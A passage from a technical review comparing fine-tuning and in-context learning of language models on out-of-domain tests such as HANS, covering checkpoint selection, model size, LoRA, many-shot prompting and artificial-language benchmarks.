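|---|---|---|---|
| OPT, RTE and MNLI | no instruction | helps only the 30B model | helps only the 30B model |
| Pythia, RTE | poor at every size | larger models do better on both RTE and HANS | larger models do better on RTE but not on HANS |

In the Pythia models, out-of-domain in-context learning appears to improve with size under the gpt-3 pattern but not under the eval-harness pattern. The results do not show whether the instructions or the label words cause this difference.

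With the minimal pattern, prompted OPT-30B would not have had the help of an instruction, and fine-tuning would probably have beaten it on HANS instead of tying. Fine-tuning seems to depend less on the wording of the pattern. Mosbach and colleagues cite earlier work in which pattern-based fine-tuning succeeded even with misleading patterns.

Choosing among many prompts can also make a useless one look good. Yauney and Mimno tried up to 200 sets of demonstrations on six language models and 16 tasks, with no more than 200 test questions per task. The best set beat random guessing in 255 of 288 experiments. In 56 of those, it did no better than the expected score of the best of the same number of random guessers.

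### Why in-domain scores can pick the wrong model

Selecting a model by in-domain accuracy avoids using the HANS labels, but it only finds a robust model if in-domain and out-of-domain accuracy rise together. The two may not rise together on MNLI, because the lexical-overlap shortcut gives the right answer for most of the pairs it applies to. *Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization* (2022) describes the same problem in other data, where misleading patterns in the validation set can favor checkpoints that do poorly on the test set.

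McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, show how little can be learned from an in-domain score. They fine-tuned BERT-base on all of MNLI 100 times, varying only the initial weights of the new classification layer and the order of the training examples. All 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on MNLI, and on average, two models gave the same answer for 93% of its sentence pairs.

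On the non-entailed lexical-overlap pairs of HANS, the same models ranged from 5% to 55%. Their results varied most on particular sentence types:

| Non-entailed lexical-overlap pairs | Lowest | Average | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject and object swapped | 0% | 19% | 66% |
| Phrase with a preposition | 4% | 41% | 76% |
| Relative clause | 9% | 33% | 67% |
| Two nouns joined by "and" | 12% | 45% | 72% |
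| Passive premise | 0% | 1% | 4% |

On entailed pairs, where the shortcut works, every model scored at least 93%. Accuracy on the whole lexical-overlap part therefore ranged from about 50% to 75%, while MNLI accuracy varied by only 1.2 points. A researcher who chose the run with the highest MNLI score would have had almost no information about which model would do better on HANS.

Like the original HANS tests of BERT, this experiment is quite different from few-shot fine-tuning of OPT. It also compared the final checkpoints of different runs, whereas checkpoint selection compares checkpoints within one run.

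The accuracy of OPT models did vary within runs, however. Mosbach and colleagues tracked it throughout fine-tuning on 128 examples, which takes 160 updates. On HANS, accuracy fluctuated heavily in some runs and changed dramatically in others after about 75 updates. They describe the models as changing their generalization "strategy" during training. Stopping a few dozen updates earlier or later can therefore give a model that behaves very differently on HANS.

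In some datasets, out-of-domain accuracy falls as in-domain accuracy rises. Teney, Oh and Lin (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, found several such cases and point out that in-domain selection then necessarily misses the models that generalize best. For OPT-30B, the checkpoints selected on HANS scored 4 points lower on MNLI. This is compatible with an inverse correlation but does not establish one, because moving away from the checkpoint with the highest MNLI score cannot raise that score, even if the two accuracies mostly rise together.

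Low HANS scores under in-domain selection may mean that fine-tuning produced no robust model, or that it produced one that in-domain selection did not pick. The higher scores under HANS selection suggest that the second explanation accounts for part of the result at 30 billion parameters. In either case, a user without out-of-domain labels ends up with a model that is not robust.

### Fifty out-of-domain examples

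Mosbach and colleagues conclude that 50 labeled out-of-domain examples are enough to pick a run's best out-of-domain checkpoint, which could solve this problem. They fine-tuned OPT-13B on 128 examples with three data seeds and scored its checkpoints on both the full out-of-domain set and 50 randomly chosen examples from it. The two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.99. The paper's text gives MNLI as the source of the training examples, but the figure caption gives RTE.

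The correlation is surprisingly high for such a small test. At an accuracy of 50%, the standard error of a score on 50 examples is

√(0.5 · 0.5 / 50) = 0.071,

or about 7 points. If each checkpoint's score had an independent error of this size, a correlation of 0.99 would require the true accuracies to have a standard deviation of about 49 points. That is almost impossible for numbers between 0 and 100.

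This is probably because all checkpoints were tested on the same 50 examples. If these happen to be easy, every score is too high by a similar amount, which leaves the correlation unchanged. Scores on 50 examples can therefore be enough to rank checkpoints well, but still give a poor estimate of each one's accuracy. Accuracy also changes a lot during training, which makes ranking easier because a checkpoint at 50% is easy to tell from one at 80%.

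Close checkpoints are harder to separate. The standard error of the difference between two models on the same n examples is

√((d − δ²) / n),

where d is the share of examples that exactly one of them gets right and δ is the true difference in accuracy. Suppose that two checkpoints differ in this way on 10% of examples and one is 4 points better. With 50 examples, the standard error is 4.4 points, and the worse checkpoint would win about one time in five if a coin decides ties. The evidence therefore supports using 50 examples to avoid bad checkpoints more than to find the single best one. It also comes from three runs of one model on one challenge set.

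Using 50 labels to choose a checkpoint would also raise the total to 66, since each model in the main comparison learned from 16 examples. Mosbach and colleagues call selection on a full evaluation set unrealistic because anyone with that many labels could use them better for training. The same objection applies to 50 labels. A user could add them to the training set or put some of them in the prompt, and either might help more than choosing a checkpoint. If the labels came from HANS, using them in these ways would mean that HANS was no longer an out-of-domain test.

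### True few-shot learning

Perez, Kiela and Cho (2021) argue in *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models* that every label used to make a choice should be counted as training data is. They distinguish true few-shot learning, which uses the same few examples for both learning and selection, from tuned few-shot learning, which uses a larger validation set to choose prompts or training settings. By this definition, in-domain selection is also tuned few-shot learning, because MNLI's validation set has thousands of labelled pairs. The "16 examples" in the main comparison include only the data the models learned from, not the labels the researchers needed to choose among the models.

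A researcher without a validation set can hold back some of the few examples. In cross-validation, the researcher splits the examples into parts, lets the model learn from all parts but one, measures its loss on the remaining part, and repeats this for each part. Perez and colleagues also tried minimum description length, which measures the loss on each part after the model has seen only the parts before it. They applied both criteria to prompts for nine language models on a fact-retrieval test, with five examples and about 12 prompts per type of fact.

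The chosen prompts scored 5 to 7 points below the best one and closed only 20 to 40% of the gap between the average and the best prompt, so the best prompt must have been roughly 6 to 12 points better than the average. For most model sizes, cross-validation beat a randomly chosen prompt only about 56% of the time, and using more examples, up to 40, did not clearly help.

Fine-tuning had the same problem. Perez and colleagues took ADAPET, a few-shot fine-tuning method for encoders, and used 32 examples to choose among four checkpoints and four settings of one training option. These are the average scores over eight language tasks:

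| How they chose among the 16 combinations | Average score |
|---|---|
| Best on validation data | 77.2 |
| Average combination | 73.9 |
| Minimum description length | 73.4 |
| Cross-validation | 73.0 |
| Worst on validation data | 69.4 |

Both criteria did slightly worse than the average combination. A preliminary analysis suggested that several thousand examples might be needed to do reliably better. All these tests were in domain, where the examples at least resemble the test data. There is little reason to expect 16 RTE or MNLI examples to identify the checkpoint that does best on HANS.

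### One rule for both methods

A fair selection rule gives both methods the same labels and about the same number of candidates. What that means depends on the labels a user is supposed to have:

| Labels for selection | Fine-tuning | In-context learning |
|---|---|---|
| None | last checkpoint of a recipe fixed in advance | pattern and order fixed in advance |
| In-domain validation set | checkpoint with the best score on it | pattern and order with the best score on it |
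| Small out-of-domain set | checkpoint with the best score on it | pattern and order with the best score on it |

In-context learning has plenty of candidates to choose from, because 16 demonstrations can go into the prompt in trillions of different orders. To match 40 checkpoints, a researcher could draw 40 random combinations of pattern and order for each set of demonstrations. Even with equal numbers of candidates, one method may gain more from selection because its candidates vary more. Reporting the candidates' average score next to the chosen candidate's score would show how much each method gains from selection.

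The final test should use different data from the data used to choose the checkpoint and pattern. Splitting HANS at random would put pairs from the same templates on both sides, so it is better to choose on some templates and test on the rest, or to choose on one challenge set and test on another. Perez and colleagues also recommend reporting every prompt and setting considered, and running the test only once, after making all choices. If the selection uses 50 out-of-domain labels in addition to the original 16 examples, both methods should count as having 66 examples.

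Of the published OPT comparisons, the one that selects by in-domain accuracy comes closest to this standard, because HANS labels influence neither method. It still selects among checkpoints for fine-tuning while using only one pattern for in-context learning. Mosbach and colleagues ran all three patterns on the entailment datasets, so selecting the pattern by in-domain accuracy too would only require reanalyzing existing runs.

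## How model size, number of examples and fine-tuning method change the outcome

The main comparison of OPT models used 16 examples and one fine-tuning method. Mosbach and colleagues also fine-tuned the models on up to 128 examples. With more examples, the larger models did better on HANS, whether the researchers picked checkpoints by in-domain or by HANS accuracy. The smallest models improved on RTE and MNLI but still did poorly on HANS.

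### Size in fine-tuned models

Even 128 examples are very few compared with a full dataset. Bandel, Goldberg and Elazar (2022), in *Lexical Generalization Improves with Larger Models and Longer Training*, fine-tuned encoders on all of MNLI and tested them on the same lexical-overlap part of HANS. They trained each model six times, and these are the median accuracies after one epoch and after six:

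| Model | Epochs | MNLI | HANS, entailed | HANS, non-entailed | HANS, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 1 | 83.8 | 97.3 | 3.6 | 50 |
| BERT-base | 6 | 84.5 | 62.0 | 43.5 | 53 |
| BERT-large | 1 | 84.9 | 91.1 | 27.6 | 59 |
| BERT-large | 6 | 85.8 | 82.6 | 68.0 | 75 |
| RoBERTa-base | 1 | 85.9 | 99.4 | 9.7 | 55 |
| RoBERTa-base | 6 | 87.1 | 98.0 | 76.8 | 87 |
| RoBERTa-large | 1 | 87.8 | 99.8 | 81.4 | 91 |
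| RoBERTa-large | 6 | 89.3 | 99.6 | 92.4 | 96 |

The last column is the mean of the two before it. In both families, the larger model did better on HANS at each stage, and longer training helped every model. Model size and longer training can partly replace each other, since RoBERTa-base after six epochs came close to RoBERTa-large after one. MNLI accuracy hardly reflects these differences, varying by less than 6 points across the table while the HANS average varies by 46.

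BERT-base is a partial exception. Bandel and colleagues measure reliance on the shortcut by subtracting accuracy on non-entailed pairs from accuracy on entailed ones. Random guessing would score about zero, which is a perfect score on this measure. With longer training, BERT-base's score fell from 93.7 to 18.5 points, but its average accuracy rose by only about 2 points, to 53%. The model no longer answered "entailment" for nearly every pair, but it had not learned to tell the two kinds apart.

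A model also doesn't need billions of parameters to do well on HANS. RoBERTa-large did so with 355 million, about as many as OPT-350M, which stayed within 2 points of chance with 16 examples under either selection rule. The two models differ in design, pretraining and amount of training data, so the 6.7-billion-parameter size at which fine-tuned OPT models began to do well is specific to OPT and to training on a handful of examples.

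Model size and longer training both helped less with duplicate questions. After six epochs on QQP, RoBERTa-large got 23.9% of the non-duplicates in PAWS-QQP right, compared with 21.9% for RoBERTa-base. The best model was ELECTRA-large, another encoder, with 42.0%, but its overall accuracy was 56.6%, far below the majority baseline of 71.8%.

Bandel and colleagues suspect that the advantage of larger models comes from pretraining. They measured the perplexity of base and large models on probable and improbable sentences from new Wikipedia articles. Perplexity is lower when a model assigns higher probability to the actual words. From base to large, it fell by 4% to 8% on probable sentences and by 15% to 33% on improbable ones. They argue that a model that predicts improbable text better may also learn more from the few training examples that contradict a shortcut.

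This is suggestive, but the percentages exaggerate the contrast. Perplexity cannot fall below 1, and the base models were already at about 2.5 on probable sentences. Log perplexity falls by about 5% on probable and 7% on improbable sentences for BERT, and by about 10% and 15% for RoBERTa. The experiment also doesn't test whether better prediction of rare sentences causes better results on HANS.

Awadalla and colleagues found no strong link between size and effective robustness, but they tested only models of up to about 1.5 billion parameters. With the same cutoff, the effect of size would not have shown up in OPT either, because OPT models of up to 1.3 billion parameters scored only 50% to 52% on HANS when fine-tuned on 16 examples.

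But the cutoff cannot explain the contrast with BERT and RoBERTa, where size mattered well below a billion parameters. The type of test is a more likely reason. HANS measures one weakness, reliance on lexical overlap, and a model that overcomes it can gain tens of points at once. Awadalla and colleagues averaged over 15 question-answering datasets, where no single shortcut decides the score. Six training runs of RoBERTa-large barely differed in effective robustness on those 15 datasets, whereas repeated runs of BERT-base fine-tuned on MNLI gave very different results on HANS. Size may therefore matter a great deal for resisting the lexical-overlap shortcut and much less for handling text from a new source.

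### Size in prompted models

Prompted OPT models scored clearly above chance on HANS only at 30 billion parameters. The much larger Megatron-Turing NLG, a 530-billion-parameter decoder from Microsoft and NVIDIA, fits this pattern, scoring 51.6% on HANS without demonstrations and 73.2% with several. In the same tests, a GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters never did significantly better than chance, however many demonstrations it received. Megatron-Turing also improved as its pretraining went on, so size was not the only factor.

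However, its demonstrations came from HANS itself. HANS has 30 sentence types, and the developers only made sure that the demonstrations were of different types from the test pair. By the usual definition this is an in-domain test, though a hard one. OPT-30B received examples from RTE or MNLI, so it was tested on a new dataset as well as new sentence types. Its scores also cover only the lexical-overlap part of HANS, so the two models' results are not directly comparable.

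Part of Megatron-Turing's gain came from how it handled the answer words, True and False, and had little to do with grammar. Without demonstrations, the model gave the two words a combined probability of about 70% and was strongly biased toward one of them. Two demonstrations raised the combined probability to 100% and reduced the bias. The remaining bias still affected accuracy, which rose from 70.2% to 73% when both demonstrations had the entailment label. This bias alone can change a comparison with fine-tuning by several points, which supports the OPT study's decision to balance the labels.

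### When more training examples help or hurt

Fine-tuning studies seem to disagree about the effect of more examples. Accuracy on HANS rose with more examples in larger OPT models, but Utama and colleagues found that it fell in the encoder RoBERTa-large. Awadalla and colleagues found that effective robustness fell in GPT models as the number of examples rose from 16 to 1,024.

Utama and colleagues used pattern-based fine-tuning with 16 to 512 examples per label, or 48 to 1,536 in total for MNLI's three labels. They drew five random samples at each size and reported the median. As the training set grew, the model clearly adopted the lexical-overlap shortcut. Its accuracy on the lexical-overlap pairs of HANS reached 100% when the pairs were entailed and fell below 10% when they were not.

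Before any fine-tuning, RoBERTa-large was much less prone to relying on word overlap. The next table compares the model with no examples and with 512 per label. SNLI is another three-label entailment dataset, and the Scramble Test is a challenge set for it that also targets word overlap. The HANS scores cover all three parts of HANS.

| Examples per label | MNLI | HANS | SNLI | Scramble Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
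| 0 | 51.1 | 62.6 | 49.7 | 64.7 |
| 512 | 84.3 | 54.8 | 88.1 | 50.1 |

Fine-tuning raised in-domain accuracy by more than 30 points but lowered accuracy on both challenge sets. The model gave more wrong answers on the same test pairs, so the drop cannot be an artifact of the measure, as a change in the generalization gap could be.

Mosbach and colleagues attribute the conflict with their own results to model size, since RoBERTa-large is far smaller than the OPT models that improved. The small OPT models did not improve on HANS either, which fits this explanation. But the same RoBERTa-large got 92.4% of the non-entailed pairs right after six epochs of training on all of MNLI, so its size did not prevent it from learning to tell entailed from non-entailed pairs.

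The number of exceptions in the training data could explain the difference. The two published counts of exceptions to the lexical-overlap rule in MNLI differ, but both imply that small random samples contain very few on average:

| Training examples from MNLI | Supporting the rule | Contradicting it |
|---|---|---|
| 48 | 0.3 | less than 0.1 |
| 1,536 | 8 | 1 to 3 |
| 392,702 (all) | 2,158 | 261 or 727 |

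A set of 1,536 examples provides some evidence for the shortcut and only one or two exceptions, which a model can memorize. It also includes many pairs in which partial overlap goes along with entailment. The full dataset contains hundreds of exceptions, enough to influence the model if it trains for long enough. RoBERTa-large could therefore lose accuracy on HANS at first and regain it with far more data. This remains a hypothesis, because nobody has measured the whole curve in one experiment and the two studies used different output layers.

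It would also explain why the studies disagree about training length. Utama and colleagues got similar results with different numbers of epochs and concluded that the amount of data mattered more than the number of updates. More passes over a small sample add no new exceptions, whereas longer training on the full dataset gives a model more chances to learn from the exceptions already there.

The larger OPT models must have improved in another way, because a random sample of 128 MNLI pairs usually contains no exceptions. They probably already had much of the grammatical knowledge from pretraining, and the additional examples, or the additional updates that came with them, helped them apply it to the task. RoBERTa-large scored 62.6% without examples, so it also had some of this knowledge, but fine-tuning on a small dataset made it use that knowledge less. It is still unclear why the same kind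 of training would help one model and harm the other. Removing neutral pairs does not seem to be the reason, since including them gave very similar results for OPT.

### Rising accuracy with falling effective robustness

The results of Awadalla and colleagues are compatible with those for OPT because effective robustness can fall while out-of-domain accuracy rises. The table shows this with invented scores for one model. It uses the same illustrative trend as before, in which the expected odds of a correct answer are a quarter as high out of domain as in domain.

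| Training examples | In-domain | Out-of-domain | Expected out-of-domain | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 60% | 40% | 27% | 13 points |
| 128 | 70% | 47% | 37% | 10 points |
| 1,024 | 80% | 55% | 50% | 5 points |

The model gets better on unfamiliar data at every step, from 40% to 55%. But its in-domain score rises even faster relative to the trend, so the expected score goes up by 23 points and effective robustness drops by 8. In general, for small changes in the two scores,

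Δρ ≈ Δs_out − β′(s_in) · Δs_in,

where β′ is the slope of the trend at the model's current in-domain score. Effective robustness falls whenever the out-of-domain gain is smaller than the in-domain gain multiplied by this slope.

Some decline is to be expected, because fully fine-tuned models define the trend and a model that starts above it becomes more like them as it trains on more of the same dataset. Awadalla and colleagues interpret the decline as overspecialization to the training task.

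### More demonstrations in the prompt

In-context learning could not use more examples in the same way. The number of demonstrations affected how well prompted OPT models performed, but adding more did not reliably improve performance. The context window also limited how many demonstrations could be compared, since the 128 RTE examples used for fine-tuning would need a window of over 8,000 tokens.

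Later models removed this limit. Bertsch, Ivgi and colleagues (2024), in *In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models*, prompted versions of Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, including one that other researchers had trained further to handle 80,000 tokens. Such a window has room for more than 1,000 short examples. The tests were classification tasks with many labels, such as sorting customers' questions to a bank into 77 types. The table gives each model's best average accuracy with randomly chosen demonstrations:

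| Dataset | Labels | Llama 2, 4,000 tokens | Llama 2, 80,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| TREC | 6 | 82.3 | 90.0 |
| TREC-fine | 50 | 61.4 | 77.2 |
| NLU | 68 | 76.9 | 87.5 |
| Banking-77 | 77 | 56.4 | 88.1 |
| Clinic-150 | 151 | 60.9 | 89.3 |

The additional training may account for some of the difference between the columns. But within the long-context model alone, going from 10 to 1,000 demonstrations raised accuracy by an average of 36.8 points. Ten demonstrations cannot cover 77 labels, so these tasks have more to gain from more demonstrations than yes/no entailment does. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B also improved on Clinic-150, but they levelled off early, and some of their gain came from producing fewer invalid labels.

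Bertsch and colleagues fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on the same datasets. With relatively few examples, in-context learning generally did better than LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains only a small number of added weights. On most datasets, LoRA did not match in-context learning even with more data. Full fine-tuning usually gave the best results, but it needed far more examples than fit in the prompt. On Clinic-150, neither kind of fine-tuning beat in-context learning with the same number of examples.

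These results favor in-context learning more than the OPT study did, which may be partly due to the output layer. The fine-tuned models had a classification layer with one output per label, and the researchers initialized each output with the word-prediction weights for the first token of the label's name. This method is somewhere between vanilla and pattern-based fine-tuning. The initialization could be a disadvantage with many labels, since different names can start with the same token. Each test used only 250 examples, so differences of 2 or 3 points are uncertain.

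A bigger limitation is that every test was in domain. Bertsch and colleagues suggest that the model mostly uses demonstrations that resemble the query instead of combining all of them into a general rule, which gives some reason to doubt that the gains from many demonstrations would carry over to a challenge set. When they let each demonstration draw only on others nearby, while the query could still use all of them, accuracy was nearly the same. Choosing similar demonstrations for each query also helped most when there were few. On Banking-77, its advantage over random choice shrank from 51.5 points with one demonstration to 4.9 with 1,500, presumably because a large random set already contains similar ones.

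If that explanation is right, a thousand MNLI demonstrations may do little to improve accuracy on HANS, because hardly any of them resemble the pairs on which the shortcut fails. Megatron-Turing NLG showed such a pattern on a smaller scale. Accuracy rose substantially with more demonstrations when they could share the test pair's sentence type, but tended to fall when they could not. In the latter case, only the largest and most thoroughly pretrained model benefited from more than the first few demonstrations.

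The outcome also depends on the kind of task. *On Many-Shot In-Context Learning for Long-Context Evaluation* (Zou, Khalifa and Wang, 2024) tested 12 long-context models on tasks where finding the most similar demonstrations is enough and on tasks that require understanding all of them. The best models did well with up to 64,000 tokens on the first kind, but many models got much worse at only 16,000 on the second. So even if a long window lets both methods use the same 128 or 1,000 examples, a model may not be able to make use of them in context.

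Few-shot comparisons depend less on the order of the demonstrations when prompts are long. Reordering 1,000 demonstrations changed less than half as many predictions as reordering ten. Order still matters, though, since grouping 1,169 demonstrations by label lowered one model's score on Clinic-150 by 25.7 points.

### Vanilla, pattern-based and LoRA fine-tuning

The main OPT results come from pattern-based fine-tuning of all weights. To test whether the results depend on the fine-tuning method, Mosbach and colleagues repeated the runs on 16 RTE examples with vanilla fine-tuning and with pattern-based fine-tuning using LoRA.

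LoRA stands for low-rank adaptation. It freezes the pretrained weights and learns a correction to some of the weight matrices. If W is such a matrix with d rows and k columns, the adapted model uses

W′ = W + BA,

where B has d rows and r columns, A has r rows and k columns, and r is small. Training changes only A and B. B usually starts at zero, so the model initially behaves exactly as before. For a square matrix of width 7,168, the width of OPT-30B, and an r of 8, this means training about 115,000 numbers instead of 51 million, or 0.2%. The corrections are also small enough to store separately for each task, so that many tasks can share one copy of the pretrained model, as they do with in-context learning.

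All three kinds of fine-tuning improved with model size on both RTE and HANS. Pattern-based fine-tuning did better overall than vanilla fine-tuning, and adding LoRA made very little difference. These runs used the checkpoints with the best HANS scores, so they can be used to compare kinds of fine-tuning with each other, but they would overstate the performance of all three in a comparison with prompting. They also cover only one training dataset.

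Other studies also find that keeping the word-prediction layer helps, although the benefit varies. Utama and colleagues report that with 512 examples per label, RoBERTa-large scored 84.3% on MNLI and 54.8% on HANS with pattern-based fine-tuning, compared with 81.4% and 52.6% with a new classification layer. The pattern-based model still relied on the shortcut. In question answering, few-shot models that kept their output layer had more effective robustness than those with a new one.

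LoRA did not generalize noticeably better than full fine-tuning, even though it leaves the pretrained weights intact and trains only a tiny correction to them. This is some evidence against the theory that in-context learning is more robust because it leaves those weights intact. Awadalla and colleagues likewise found that none of four methods that train few weights, including LoRA, was clearly more or less robust than full fine-tuning.

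However, LoRA limits the form of the correction and not its size, so a model can still move far from its original behavior. Utama and colleagues restricted the distance directly. To the ordinary training loss L_FT, they added a penalty for moving each weight θᵢ away from its pretrained value θᵢ*:

L = α · L_FT + (1 − α) · (λ/2) · Σ (θᵢ − θᵢ*)².

Here λ sets the strength of the penalty and α sets the balance between its two parts. With 512 examples per label, the penalty raised RoBERTa-large's HANS accuracy from 54.8% to 60.2% and lowered its MNLI accuracy only from 84.3% to 82.7%. Freezing the lower 18 layers did slightly better on HANS, at 61.6%, but cut MNLI accuracy to 76.5%. Staying close to the pretrained weights preserved some of the model's initial resistance to the shortcut, though neither method reached the 62.6% it scored on HANS before fine-tuning.

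If LoRA can substitute for full fine-tuning, it could also extend size-matched comparisons to larger models. Mosbach and colleagues did not have enough memory to fine-tune all the weights of OPT-66B. With LoRA, the frozen weights need only two bytes each, and the optimizer tracks less than 1% as many numbers as in full fine-tuning. OPT-66B would then need about 132 GB and OPT-175B about 350 GB, plus working memory for training, on machines with 640 GB. Researchers could then test whether prompted models overtake fine-tuned ones beyond 30 billion parameters.

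## Repeating the comparison on artificial languages

MNLI has been public since 2018 and HANS since 2019, so a language model may have seen the test pairs, and even their labels, during pretraining. Such test-set contamination could favor one method even though both start from the same weights. For instance, fine-tuning on new examples might overwrite some of the memorized answers, which would then help in-context learning more.

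Ghosh and colleagues avoided the problem by replacing English with strings of symbols that follow invented rules. Fine-tuning did better than in-context learning when the test strings followed the same rules as the examples, but the two methods did about equally well when the rules changed.

Their evidence that MNLI is contaminated is weak. Qwen-2.5-7B, a model from 2024, scored much higher on MNLI than the other models they tried, with both methods. Contamination could explain the gap, but Qwen-2.5-7B could also just be a better model. The general worry about contamination doesn't depend on this case, though. Ghosh, Gummadi and Terzi point out in *A Formal Language Benchmark for LLMs* that researchers often know little about a language model's training data.

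### A grammar and one of its strings

A formal language is a set of strings that exact rules define, and the rules together form a grammar. In a context-free grammar, each rule replaces one symbol with a sequence of others, whatever stands next to it. A probabilistic grammar also gives each rule a probability. This is the main grammar in the study:

| Symbol | Replacements, each with probability 1/2 |
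|---|---|
| A19 | A18 A16, or A16 A18 A17 |
| A18 | A15 A14 A13, or A14 A15 A13 |
| A17 | A14 A13 A15, or A13 A14 A15 |
| A16 | A14 A15, or A15 A14 |
| A15 | A11 A12 A10, or A12 A10 A11 |
| A14 | A11 A10 A12, or A10 A11 A12 |
| A13 | A10 A12 A11, or A12 A11 A10 |
| A12 | 987, or 87 |
| A11 | 65, or 645 |
| A10 | 31, or 123 |

Every string starts as A19, and the rules apply until only digits remain. One possible derivation is:

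```
A19
A18 A16
A15 A14 A13 A14 A15
A11 A12 A10 | A11 A10 A12 | A10 A12 A11 | A10 A11 A12 | A12 A10 A11
65 987 31   | 645 123 87  | 31 987 645  | 123 65 87   | 987 31 645
```

The model receives only the 38 digits, without the grouping. The derivation involves 23 choices between two equally likely rules, so this string has a probability of (1/2)²³, or about 1 in 8.4 million. The grammar can produce about 4 million shorter strings like this one, with five groups of digits, and 34 billion longer ones with eight. The test strings are therefore very unlikely to have appeared in a model's pretraining data.

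### Three conditions for a fair comparison

Ghosh and colleagues argue that a fair comparison needs a precisely defined task, equal resources and a score that means the same thing for both methods.

The grammar defines the task, since a parser can check whether any string is valid. The researchers left out instructions because models may interpret the same instruction differently. The prompt consists of the example strings, with a separator such as a semicolon between them, followed by the test string. Fine-tuning uses the same example strings.

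They tested 18 openly released models from six families, with 0.5 to 13 billion parameters. They repeatedly doubled the number of example strings from 1 to 1,024, though in-context learning stopped earlier if a model's context window was too small. Each test used 1,024 new strings. They repeated every experiment with three random samples of examples.

"Equal resources" here means equal data, because the two methods use their computation at different stages. Each method ran at its best setting, which was the best of 50 epochs for fine-tuning and the best of five prompts for in-context learning. The prompts repeated the examples 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 times.

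That gives fine-tuning ten times as many candidates, and the paper does not describe separate validation strings to choose among them. If all scores varied independently and by the same amount, luck alone would raise the best of 50 by 2.25 standard deviations and the best of five by 1.16. The real difference is probably much smaller, since neighboring epochs produce similar models. However, repeating the examples only made in-context learning worse, so it effectively had one good candidate.

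The task may also favor fine-tuning more than entailment does, because the strings have no labels and the model learns to predict every digit. Sixteen strings contain about 780 digits, whereas sixteen labelled sentence pairs gave the OPT models only 16 target words to learn from.

### Scoring valid and invalid strings

A model's loss on a string measures how badly it predicts the symbols. For a string s with n symbols, it is

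loss(s) = −(1/n) · Σ log p(sᵢ | s₁ … sᵢ₋₁).

A low loss doesn't prove that a model has learned the rules. As Mistral-7B received more examples, its loss fell on valid strings and also on invalid strings that closely resembled them.

The researchers therefore tested whether a model gives valid strings a lower loss than invalid ones. They made the invalid strings by adding, deleting or replacing symbols at random positions. In the strictest version, which they used for the main results, each invalid string is one edit away from a valid one. Some edits, such as deleting the 9 from 987, produce another valid string, so the parser has to confirm that each edited string is invalid.

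The score is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC). Here it equals the probability that a randomly chosen valid string has a lower loss than a randomly chosen invalid one, with ties counting half. Suppose three valid strings have losses of 0.30, 0.42 and 0.55, and three invalid ones have losses of 0.50, 0.60 and 0.70. The valid string has the lower loss in eight of the nine possible pairs, so the AUC is 8/9, or about 0.89. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 on average, and perfect separation gives 1.

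One wrong digit changes the average loss only a little. If a model gives that digit a probability of 1 in 1,000, the digit adds 6.9 to the total loss, or 0.18 to the average over 38 digits. The average losses of valid strings can differ by as much. Under the grammar's own probabilities, the shorter strings have average losses from about 0.35 to 0.53, because they are equally probable but have between 30 and 45 digits. A model with an AUC close to 1 must therefore give nearly all wrong digits a very low probability.

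### Results on the trained language

With enough examples, such as 512, every fine-tuned model reached an AUC above 0.99. In-context learning varied much more between model families:

| Family | Fine-tuning, average AUC | In-context learning, AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 0.93 | 0.77 |
| Qwen | 0.92 | 0.78 |
| Mistral | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| OPT | 0.91 | 0.64 |
| Gemma | 0.90 | 0.69 |
| Pythia | 0.90 | 0.61 |
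| Llama-3 | 0.88 | 0.59 |

The two columns are not directly comparable, because the fine-tuning average covers training sets of 1 to 1,024 strings, while the in-context results use at most 32, the most that fit into every model's context window. But when models of about 7 billion parameters were given equal numbers of examples, fine-tuning usually did better, and its lead grew with the number of examples. In-context learning came close in Qwen-2.5-7B, Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B.

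Size made little difference to fine-tuning. It helped in-context learning in some families, since the largest Qwen, Pythia and Llama-2 models were the best prompted models in their families. In other families the order was different:

- Mistral-7B did better than the 12-billion-parameter Mistral.
- OPT-1.3B did better than OPT-6.7B.
- Llama-3.1-8B did worse than the Llama-3.2 models with 1 and 3 billion parameters.

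The family mattered more than the size. Prompted Qwen-2.5 with 0.5 billion parameters did better than prompted OPT-6.7B.

The earlier size-matched study by Mosbach and colleagues used OPT and Pythia, two of the three weakest families in the table at in-context learning. Their results might have been more favorable to prompting with Qwen or Mistral models. This is a reason to repeat the HANS experiments with other families, but it doesn't show that their results are wrong, because skill at continuing digit strings may not carry over to entailment.

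Ghosh and colleagues created six languages by combining two grammars with three alphabets: digits, Latin letters, and tokens that are rare in pretraining data. With Qwen-2.5-7B, fine-tuning did better than in-context learning on all six. Changing the alphabet affected the results more than changing the grammar did, especially for in-context learning, which did worst with the rare tokens.

An artificial language therefore removes contamination but not the influence of pretraining. The test strings are new, but some models learned more about the symbols in them during pretraining than others did. Fine-tuning can compensate by adjusting the weights, while a prompted model has to rely on what it already learned.

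A longer prompt did not close the gap. Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B accept up to 128,000 tokens, but they stopped improving before the prompt reached 1,536 examples, about 77,000 tokens. By then, the models predicted new strings about as well as strings already in the prompt. Their loss rose again near the token limit.

The researchers also compared the two methods' losses on the same test strings. The correlation was positive but below 0.8, and it tended to fall as the number of examples grew. Mostly the same strings were hard for both methods when both had learned little, but this overlap shrank once they had learned the language better.

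### Languages with changed rules

In the out-of-domain test, the models learned the main language and were then evaluated on five others with one to five changed rules. The nearest language has a new rule that turns A10 into 132. The second adds a rule that turns A11 into 56, and the third adds one that turns A12 into 879.

Fine-tuning and in-context learning performed about equally on all five languages, and both did well only on the one closest to the original. Fine-tuning had done better on the original language, but its lead disappeared after a small change to the grammar.

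In the appendix, the fourth and fifth changes introduce 31 and 87, which are already in the original grammar. This is probably a misprint. If it isn't, the last two languages are no further from the original than the third. The main result holds either way, because both methods had already failed by then.

Equal scores are harder to interpret here. On HANS, a sentence pair has the same correct label as it would in MNLI, but changing the grammar changes the correct answers. A string that contains 132 is invalid in the original language but can be valid in the new one. In the terms of Hupkes and colleagues, p(y | x) has changed, where x is a string and y is its label, valid or invalid.

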